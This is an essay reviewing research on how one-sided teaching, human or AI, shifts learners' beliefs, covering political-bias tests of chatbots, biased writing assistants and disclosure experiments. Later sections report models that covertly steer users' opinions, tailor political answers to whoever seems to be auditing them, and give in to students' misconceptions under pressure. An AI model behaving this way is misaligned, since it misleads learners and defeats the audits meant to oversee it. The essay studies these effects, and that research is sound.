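Governments and churches have taught whole generations of pupils one side of contested questions. When a reform of such teaching reaches some regions before others, researchers can compare pupils of nearly the same age who had different lessons. The teachers were people, but years of these lessons are much closer to a school year with a one-sided AI tutor than half an hour with a chatbot is.

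### New politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly all of China's provinces introduced new politics textbooks for pupils starting senior high school (grades 10 to 12). The government openly wanted to change what pupils believed. The Ministry of Education said that education should "form in students a correct worldview". The new books added sections on the rule of law as the source of the government's authority, on "orderly" political participation under the Communist Party, and on the waste and inequality that unregulated markets cause.

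Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013, one to four years after they had left school. When a province switched textbooks, all pupils who started that year used the new books throughout, while those a year ahead finished with the old ones. Suppose trust in officials, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.0 among a province's last pupils with the old books and 3.2 among its first pupils with the new ones. Suppose it also rose from 3.10 to 3.15 between the same two year groups in a province that kept its old books. Trust would probably have risen by about the same 0.05 in the first province without the new books, so their estimated effect is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

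Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These attitudes moved by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, enough to take an average student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and the 58th. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who adopt a view because of the teaching, out of those who would not otherwise hold it. The median rate was 8%, so if 60 of 100 students would not otherwise have held a view, about five of them adopted it because of the books.

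The government did not get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity hardly changed, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly instead of rising, perhaps because they thought environmental protection would slow economic growth. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but their political activity did not clearly change.

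Only 18.6% of Peking University's undergraduates answered the survey. The researchers later questioned 347 students who had not, and the effects went in the same direction on 8 of 12 measures. Some students may have hidden their real opinions, but 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5, so many were willing to be critical. It is harder to know whether the result applies to other pupils. The university's students are unusually good at learning textbook material, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could make it smaller.

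The Communist Party's government was also responsible for the old books, so the study compares one official curriculum with another. It can't show how either affected students' views compared with balanced lessons. Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can "effectively indoctrinate students", but they did not test whether good reasons could still change the students' minds, a test that the working definition of indoctrination would require.

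### The end of compulsory religious education in Germany

West German schools taught religion openly from one side. The churches approved the teachers, who taught Catholic or Protestant doctrine. Pupils who finished high school had about 1,000 hours of religious instruction, compared with 240 hours of physics. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven West German states began to let families choose a non-denominational ethics course instead.

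Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2024), in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, used surveys of up to 58,000 adults to compare people who started school before and after these reforms. Those who started afterwards were less religious by 7% of a standard deviation. The reforms lowered the share who described themselves as religious by 2.9 percentage points, compared with an overall average of 52%. Churchgoing and church membership fell by similar amounts. The effects appeared mostly in Catholic areas. Trust, volunteering, political interest and voting did not change, which is consistent with pupils who dropped religion still having lessons about values.

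The fall in religiosity looks small for a subject that took 1,000 hours, but most pupils kept attending. Only about a fifth of West German pupils now take ethics or a similar subject. If the whole effect came from a fifth of pupils, they would have become about 15 percentage points less likely to be religious (2.9 ÷ 0.2). That figure is probably too high, because the reforms also affected pupils who stayed. Bavaria's Catholic curriculum did not mention non-Christian religions in 1967, but by 1979 it had a section on them. Pupils could also see that society now accepted people who opted out.

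With only eleven states, chance is hard to rule out. Arold and colleagues randomly swapped the reform dates between states 1,000 times, and slightly fewer than one in ten of these shuffles produced as large a fall in religiosity as the real dates did. A comparison of neighbouring counties across state borders gave stronger evidence, showing a fall of 16% of a standard deviation.

### Lessons on the ethics of eating meat

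Hand gives not eating meat as an example of a controversial moral standard, so lessons about it can show what happens when students study a case for one side of a contested moral question. The lessons researchers have tested lasted about an hour, not years, but they were part of real university courses, and the researchers could see what students bought for lunch. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who ran the experiments, told UC Riverside (2020) that earlier evidence suggested ethics teaching usually has little effect on people's choices.

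In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. By the measure used in the Chinese study, that is a persuasion rate of about 20% (14 ÷ 71).

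The students' behaviour changed too. According to campus receipts for 495 students, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound in the two months monitored. Nobody knows whether the change lasted for years.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), the same researchers had 730 students read and discuss James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism. Half also watched an advocacy film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference, so the reading and discussion seem to have changed opinions without upsetting pictures. But the experiments can't separate the effect of Rachels's reasons from the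 influence of classmates or the teaching assistant. They also didn't test whether students could explain the case for eating meat.

### Professors and their students' politics

American universities seem to offer a test of longer exposure, because their professors lean left. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, matched staff at 33 leading state universities to voter records. At the average university, 41% were registered Democrats or had voted in Democratic primaries, and 12% were Republicans by the same measure. At the one university they studied in detail, the share of students who called themselves liberal rose from 61% to 69% during college, among those who answered its survey more than once.

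Left-leaning students often choose left-leaning subjects, so the researchers compared students who took the same course under different instructors. In a sample of 43,321 students, taking about three more introductory or intermediate courses with Democratic instructors made a student 0.4 percentage points less likely to be a Democrat at the end of college, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about half a percentage point.

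Classmates had a small effect. If the share of liberals in a student's classes was 10 percentage points higher, the student was 0.5 percentage points more likely to end up a Democrat. Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist at New York University, told The College Fix that there is considerably more evidence that peers and campus life influence students than that professors directly persuade them. A study by one Republican and one Democratic professor, described by Inside Higher Ed, also found no evidence of indoctrination.

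Pressure from instructors may backfire. Good Authority's *Professors change few minds on politics* reports that students who often felt political pressure from instructors were slightly more likely than other students to become conservative. However, conservative students report pressure more often in the first place, so the pressure may not have caused the change.

These results do not rule out an effect of one-sided teaching, because most of the professors may not have taught that way. Course descriptions by Democratic instructors mentioned topics such as racism or feminism about as often as other instructors' descriptions of the same courses, but the researchers could not see what anyone said in class. Party affiliation is also a coarse measure, since a student can change their mind about the minimum wage without changing party.

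### Why the results differ

The cases differ most clearly in whether the lessons changed. Chinese pupils had new textbooks, German pupils had an alternative to church doctrine, and the philosophy students read an argument about meat. In the study that found no effect, Baum and colleagues kept the course the same and changed only the instructor's party.

Where teaching did change beliefs, the changes stayed close to the subject of the lessons. Chinese students trusted officials more but did not trust banks or foreign investors more. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) found a similar pattern on a settled question. When American states expanded coverage of evolution in their school standards, pupils were more likely to believe in evolution as adults, but they did not become less religious or change their politics.

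Whether pupils already have a view probably matters too. German children from Catholic families had usually learned about Catholicism at home and in church before their first lesson, so the school had less to add. Chinese teenagers probably knew less about how their government worked, and the new textbooks gave them facts as well as opinions. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new ones knew more about local elections.

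Age and years of exposure explain less of the difference between these results than one might expect. The German pupils started youngest and had the most hours of teaching, but the measured effect was small. About an hour on meat ethics had a large effect on philosophy students. However, the German figure includes all the pupils who kept attending religion lessons, and the philosophy students gave their opinions soon after the discussion, when an effect is likely to be strongest. A fair comparison would need the same lesson taught to different ages for different lengths of time.

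Competing sources gave the Chinese students limited protection from the new textbooks. The students had the internet and knew that the Party shaped their textbooks. Those who followed foreign media held different opinions on average, but the new books affected them about as much as they affected everyone else. American students hear from many professors and spend more time socialising than in class, so any one instructor has more competition than the Chinese textbooks had.

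The Chinese lessons were compulsory and counted towards university entrance. Science pupils took a politics test with much less at stake, but most of the effects were about as large for them, so exam pressure doesn't seem to be the main explanation. American students choose many of their courses, and those who choose Democratic instructors often agree with them already, so the instructors have fewer students to persuade.

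### What carries over to an AI tutor

None of these studies involved AI, so any conclusion drawn from them about an AI tutor is an inference. The table compares each case with a one-sided AI tutor that a school requires pupils to use for several years.

| Human teaching | What the AI tutor shares with it | How the AI tutor differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese textbooks | One authority can set the content for a whole country | It answers each pupil's objections and is available at any hour |
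| German religion lessons | Teaching from one standpoint for years | It has no congregation or known teacher behind it |
| Meat-ethics classes | An argued case followed by discussion | No classmates object or change their lunch together |
| Democratic professors | A possible lean that nobody has announced | One model may teach every subject, so other teachers' leanings don't offset its own |

A tutor instructed to argue against raising the minimum wage is more like the Chinese textbooks than a Democratic professor, because the instructions change the lesson itself. Such a tutor would probably shift some pupils' attitudes for years but not convert most of a class. A tutor with latent bias is harder to classify, because it resembles the textbooks if the bias affects which arguments it presents, and the professors if the bias hardly shows in lessons.

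The likely size of the shift is uncertain. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the Chinese effects would be 3 to 6 points, similar to the 3 points that remained a month after one conversation with GPT-4o. This comparison probably understates the textbooks' influence, because the chatbot study measured opinions on the exact claim the model had argued for, while the Chinese survey measured broad attitudes and compared two official curricula. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that the effects of a tutor's sessions add up to 30 points or more over a year.

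An AI tutor could influence pupils more than a textbook does, because it replies to them personally and because no classmates are present. In a class on euthanasia, a pupil may hear another pupil describe a grandparent's death and realise that the teacher has left something out. A pupil alone with a tutor has to work out what is missing without that help. But some pupils may treat a tutor as a homework tool and care less about its opinions than about a teacher's.

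Researchers could test these inferences with the method that Cantoni and colleagues used in China. In El Salvador, for example, AI tutors are reaching public schools in stages, so researchers could survey neighbouring year groups on contested questions and compare their answers in schools that got the tutors early and schools that got them late. This would measure the effect of the whole reform, including the teacher training, unless some schools got the training without the tutor.

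## Whether a tutor that tries to be neutral can be

If no tutor can be neutral, a school that describes its tutor as neutral is misleading its pupils, and a tutor that openly argues for one side may be more honest. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the university, wants AI companies to make their value systems clear so that people know what they are using. A tutor with a stated standpoint would seem to meet that demand.

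The strength of this argument depends on how biased a tutor is when its developer wants balance. The developer can avoid prompted bias by leaving political instructions out of the system prompt, but latent bias remains because it comes from the model's training.

### What the history summaries did to readers' opinions

In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the uninstructed summaries in the role of a historian and teacher, which is much like the role of an AI tutor. To get the slanted summaries, the researchers first gave the model survey questions about American politics with the answers a liberal or conservative would give. A developer who gave a tutor a political personality could slant its lessons in the same way without telling it to argue for anything.

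After reading, people gave their opinions on questions such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The table shows the average opinions on a five-point scale, where higher scores are more liberal. The last column divides each difference by the standard deviation.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
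| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

If opinions follow a normal curve, the average reader of the uninstructed summary ended up more liberal than about 56% of those who read the Wikipedia version. If the summary had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries moved conservatives by 0.17 points and had no clear effect on liberals or moderates. The uninstructed summaries had no clear effect on any of the three groups separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no effect. That fits poorly with the overall result, so the evidence that latent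 bias changed opinions is weaker than the evidence that the deliberate liberal slant did.

The experiment also covered only one model, from 2024, and two events, both left-wing protests. GPT-4o leaned the same way when it summarised other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, but Shu and colleagues did not test how those summaries affected readers.

The experiment also can't show how far GPT-4o's uninstructed summaries are from neutral, because its baseline is Wikipedia, which may itself lean. If the two Wikipedia articles lean slightly conservative, the summaries may be closer to neutral than they look, and if the articles lean liberal, the summaries are further from it. The experiment still suggests that pupils' views would shift a little if they switched from Wikipedia to GPT-4o. Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says in Yale University's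 *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't test this, since each participant read about each event only once.

### Better recall, even from slanted summaries

The same researchers also tested what people remembered, in two experiments reported in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a blog post by experts or a summary by GPT-4o. The second, apparently with the same people as the opinion study, compared Wikipedia with the three kinds of AI summary.

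Both times, people who had read the ordinary AI summary answered more factual questions correctly than those who had read the human-written Wikipedia text. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, so the average reader of the AI summary did better than about 68% of Wikipedia readers. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also scored higher than Wikipedia readers, and telling people that an AI had written the text made no clear difference.

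The first experiment favoured the AI because the researchers had told it which questions its summary should answer. In the second, they chose questions that every version answered. The AI's sentences tended to be shorter and easier to read, which may explain the result. People took the test straight after reading, so the test didn't measure what they would have remembered a month later.

A school that judged its tutor by factual tests might therefore see that pupils were learning more but never notice that their opinions were also shifting.

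### How a lean gets into accurate text

Suppose raising the minimum wage is forecast to increase the pay of 10 million workers and put another million out of work. A tutor can report this forecast accurately and still favour a side.

| What the tutor chooses | Favours a rise | Favours no rise |
|---|---|---|
| Which example to include | A cleaner who can now pay her rent | A café that had to close |
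| Which fact comes last | "A million would lose their jobs, but 10 million would earn more" | "Ten million would earn more, but a million would lose their jobs" |
| Which words to use | "A living wage" | "A government wage mandate" |
| Which view has to defend itself | "Why do some employers still resist a rise?" | "How can supporters justify the lost jobs?" |

The last row matters most for a tutor that teaches by asking questions. If the tutor keeps asking supporters of a wage rise to justify their view, the pupil may come to see leaving the wage alone as the normal position, even though the tutor has never said so.

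Models can also change the slant of what other people write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that several popular families of models pushed people's texts on contested topics in particular directions when asked to edit them, such as towards gun control and against atheism. A pupil who asks a tutor to improve an essay may get back one that expresses a slightly different opinion. The same paper also reports an anti-abortion bias in Grok's explanations of posts on X, and traces it to specific design choices. A tutor's developer could likewise introduce a bias without writing anything political in the system prompt.

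A tutor that searches the web also has to choose its sources. When researchers asked Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the 2026 American midterm elections, its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. The search results also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

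### How makers measure even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair are requests for the same kind of help, written from opposing political sides, with tasks ranging from essays to funny stories. A second model grades whether both answers are equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

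In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from funny stories with a political message and attempts to persuade the user, which a neutral tutor would seldom need to write.

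Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the 2025 answers, including its own. When GPT-5 also graded some of them, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. This agreement shows that the models grade consistently, but they could share a bias. They also applied different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked.

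OpenAI looks for bias in individual answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
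- covering one legitimate side more than another
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

The worst bias scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, both older models, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI has since released newer models. Emotional questions produced more bias than calm ones, and emotional liberal questions produced the most. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero.

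OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses aren't about politics. If one in 1,000 were, up to 10% of the political responses could show signs of bias, which would be a high rate for a civics class.

These scores also may not apply to a given tutor. Anthropic says that developers who build on Claude don't have to follow the company's standards of even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values. A developer who wants a neutral tutor would have to test the finished product, including its system prompt.

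### What outsiders found

For the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models political questions and classified the arguments in their answers. AInauten's summary of the test, with the same title, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while more than 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers included arguments from both sides. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and arguments from both sides in 57%.

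These results look worse than the makers' scores partly because the models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, which left little room for a second side, though Gemini nearly always included one. The tests also differ: Anthropic checks whether a model helps each side equally well when asked, while Schaul checked which side's arguments appear when nobody has asked for either. A model could do well on Anthropic's test and badly on Schaul's, and pupils who don't yet know what the sides are depend on the model to raise both without being asked.

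Neutrality also depends on the audience. When Stray and colleagues had Americans rate the models' ordinary answers, every model except Grok got more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. But Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most of the six models tested usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics when researchers compared about 148,000 of the models' texts with the positions of Sweden's political parties. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The studies used different issues and methods, but an answer that is central in Sweden may well be left-wing in the United States. A tutor sold in both countries can't be neutral by the standards of each unless it answers differently in each.

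Models can also adjust to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked six models political questions, sometimes adding that the questioner was a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. The paper concludes that audits partly measure a model's tendency to please the person it takes to be testing it. A tutor learns far more about a pupil than one sentence can reveal. It could lean left with left-wing pupils and right with right-wing ones, and a test that averaged over all of them would find no bias.

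### One pair of prompts and forty choices

A paired test might include these two prompts:

- "Write a persuasive essay arguing that the minimum wage should rise to $15."
- "Write a persuasive essay arguing that the minimum wage should not rise to $15."

A model would fail if it answered the first request with a full essay with figures and the second with a few bullet points. It would also lose marks if it refused one of the requests. A grader could notice if only one essay warned that many economists disagree.

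But a pupil learning about the minimum wage may never ask for either essay. The pupil asks what the minimum wage does, the tutor explains, and they talk about it over several lessons. Both essays could also leave out the same third option, such as a tax credit for low earners, and the model would still pass.

Suppose the tutor has 40 occasions in these lessons to bring up a new piece of evidence on whether a higher minimum wage leads to job losses. Each time, it chooses between two equally good pieces, one for each answer, and it picks the one that suggests losses 55% of the time. On average, the pupil hears 22 pieces that suggest losses and 18 that suggest none. If each piece shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 towards the answer it supports, like the studies in the earlier example, a pupil who started undecided and weighed every piece correctly would reach odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1,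 in favour of losses. The pupil would be 84% sure that the losses are real, even though the evidence available to the tutor was evenly balanced.

Real pupils don't keep such an exact count. A tutor that chose at random would often be just as lopsided with one pupil, but it would favour different answers with different pupils, while a tutor that leans one way would push a whole year group in the same direction.

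No single reply would look biased. A tester would have to examine about 780 such choices to have an 80% chance of detecting this lean by the usual statistical standard. A parent has only the 40 choices from one child, but a school could get 800 by combining the transcripts of 20 pupils.

A developer could also extend the paired test to whole conversations. One simulated pupil would argue for a higher minimum wage and mention her badly paid Saturday job, while another would argue against it and mention his parents' struggling shop. The developer would compare how many objections the tutor raised with each pupil, how hard it pressed them, and how readily it conceded a good point. Anthropic acknowledges that its own test covers only single answers to short prompts, mostly about American politics.

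### Whether imperfect neutrality is better than none

The results give little reason to expect a perfectly neutral tutor, and people don't agree on where the neutral point is. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias. But some tutors are much more balanced than others. Llama 4 scored 66% and Gemini scored 97% on the same test, so a school choosing between them would have good reason to prefer Gemini. Developers can also make tutors more balanced. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

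Deliberate advocacy also seems to move people further. The uninstructed history summaries shifted opinions by 0.10 on a scale 4 points wide, or 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The models used to persuade people in the Levers study shifted opinions by 9.4 points. The comparison is rough because one experiment used short texts and the other used conversations, but the liberal summaries in the history experiment also suggest that advocacy has a larger effect.

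Open advocacy has its own problem, because a tutor's declared standpoint can differ from the one it argues for. Gab says it built its chatbot Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, but The Decoder reports that in the Washington Post's test, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. A pupil who tried to correct for the conservative bias Gab advertised would have corrected in the wrong direction.

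Other models may also resist some instructions to take a side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested whether models could describe a topic with a subtle left-wing or right-wing slant. In its tests, Grok 4.3 produced a usable pair of descriptions 99.4% of the time, but some leading models refused to write with a subtle right-wing slant or slanted the text to the left instead. A school that wanted an openly conservative tutor would therefore have to measure the tutor's lean as carefully as a school that wanted a neutral one.

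A supposedly neutral tutor may still be biased in ways pupils don't expect, but a school can partly address this without choosing a side. It could aim for balance, test the tutor's conversations and tell pupils what it found, for instance that the tutor tends to bring up more evidence for job losses than against them. This warning helps only if pupils can use it to correct for the bias, and experiments with biased writing suggestions give some reason to doubt that they can.

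## Whether learners notice the influence and go on judging for themselves

All four views of the tutor's role rely on pupils judging for themselves. To check whether pupils do so, a school must be able to measure epistemic autonomy.

### Five ways to measure autonomy

The easiest way to check whether learners still judge for themselves is to ask them how free they felt, how much they trust the AI, or whether it was fair, as Sway's student surveys did. This is the weakest measure, because influence that a person hasn't noticed can't lower the rating. A pupil whom a tutor has subtly steered may even give a higher rating than a pupil annoyed by a good tutor's hard questions.

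People also misremember what they used to think. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked American undergraduates whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Weeks later, the students read a text arguing for one side, rated their belief again and tried to recall their first answer. They tended to remember it as closer to their current belief than it had been.

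Wolfe and Williams also describe a 1973 experiment in which high school students discussed whether to bus pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. The members of each group agreed at the start, except for one who was secretly working for the researchers and argued the opposite. The students moved towards that member's position, then remembered their original opinions as closer to their new ones than to those they had first given. Pupils may therefore honestly say that a tutor hasn't changed their minds when it has.

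Comparing a pupil's recorded belief with their later memory of it is a better measure of whether they noticed the influence. But noticing it may not protect them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites research by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models shifted people's policy opinions and how they divided a budget. Recognising the bias did little to protect people, and knowing more about AI helped only slightly.

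Asking pupils to state the opposing case, as the harder version of Sway's quiz does, tests their knowledge but not their open-mindedness. Another measure is whether pupils look for sources other than the tutor. This records what they actually do, but a pupil who opens three websites that all agree with the tutor has done little to check what it taught.

The last measure is whether pupils revise a belief when they meet good evidence against it. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, used a questionnaire to measure whether people think beliefs should follow the evidence, but a dogmatic person can sincerely agree that they should. *Thinking about Believing* measured actual revision in an experiment. People moved towards counterevidence after reflecting on it, even when the researchers had asked them only to think about how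 the passage was written. A test of revision needs both good and bad evidence, because someone who moves towards every passage they read isn't judging the evidence.

### Biased writing suggestions

Pupils often use AI to help them write, and a writing tool can influence them without appearing to argue. In an early test, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some used a writing assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

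*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two further experiments by some of the same researchers. Dolan (2026) describes their design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could accept each by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

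People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. That is somewhat more than the average effect of a conversation in the Levers study. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the suggestions did more than supply information. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions.

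In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded the participants' opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the view those suggestions favoured, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not shift.

Few participants noticed the assistant's influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. A school that relied on such self-reports would have rated the tool well and missed its influence.

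In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the suggestions' bias before they wrote, and warned others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need a warning at the moment they see a suggestion.

The experiments were not designed to show why opinions moved. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. Writing may also have made one side's arguments come to mind more easily. If either of the first two explanations is right, a pupil whose tutor helps with an essay against raising the minimum wage could be partly persuading herself, like the debaters who came to believe their assigned side. The researchers measured only short-term changes, so the experiments don't show whether a term of such essays would have a larger effect.

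Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. A teacher could easily require pupils to do the same, though the experiments did not test whether it works.

### Labels, warnings and disclosed instructions

Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

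Disclosing an AI's instructions limits its influence more than labelling its content as AI-generated. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Among people who saw no notice, opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's side. Among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, they moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points.

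The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in each group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered seeing one. The card gave people information they couldn't have worked out so easily. They became more aware that somebody had tried to persuade them, and they argued back more but were hardly any angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

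This is encouraging for the idea of showing pupils a tutor's instructions, but half of the effect remained, and the participants were adults in a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such a notice. A pupil who sees the same banner above every lesson may stop reading it by half-term. Disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever writes the notice, and it can't reveal latent bias.

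The cards worked, while the warnings about biased writing suggestions did not. This may be because the cards were more specific, since they named the side and quoted the instructions. It may also be easier to resist a chatbot that argues openly than a suggestion that fits into one's own sentence. No experiment has compared these explanations directly, so a school shouldn't assume that a notice that works in a debate with the tutor will also work when the tutor helps with essays.

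A warning can also make people resist good arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' mistaken beliefs about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some people saw a message beforehand, and one suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party made it 28% less persuasive. Without the message, 34.4% of people fully reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest version. These people wrote and argued more, which might look like independent thinking in a transcript, but more of them kept a belief that economists reject. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

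A drop in persuasion is therefore not enough to show that a warning protects autonomy. A warning that protects autonomy should weaken bad arguments more than good ones, but none of these experiments compared the effects on good and bad arguments.

### Detail and a confident tone

A tutor's tone can also affect belief without giving the learner a reason. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 American adults rate each of 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from 0 to 100, before and after reading a short AI answer about it. The answers contained either a little or a lot of supporting detail, such as sources and statistics. They were worded with hedges like "might", neutrally, or with phrases such as "undoubtedly". The wording changed how sure the AI sounded but not the information it gave.

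Beliefs moved towards the AI's answer by 10.6 points on average when it hedged, 15.6 when it was neutral and 13.2 when it was emphatic. People were also more likely to switch sides after a neutral answer than after a hedged one. Emphatic answers did not have this effect, perhaps because people found them pushy. Detailed answers shifted beliefs more and caused more switches than brief ones.

Giving more weight to a confident source can be reasonable if its confidence reflects how often it is right. In this experiment it did not, because the researchers varied the tone independently of the content. A tutor should therefore sound sure that employers must pay the legal minimum, and less sure about how many jobs a higher minimum would cost. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to check an answer for themselves when the AI said it was unsure, so honest hedging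 might also encourage pupils to look for other sources.

Participants seemed to have some sense of this influence, rating it at 57 out of 100 for hedged answers, 63 for neutral ones and 62 for emphatic ones. This doesn't contradict the writing experiments, because here the AI openly gave an answer and the slider showed people their earlier rating. Tone mattered most when people started with weak beliefs, as many pupils do about the minimum wage.

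### A tutor that gives in

An AI tutor can also fail by agreeing too readily. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted or blurred a misconception in 14.1% of 4,529 replies to simulated students who had pressed them to agree. GPT-5.2 did so in 28.6% of economics conversations in which the student appealed for sympathy.

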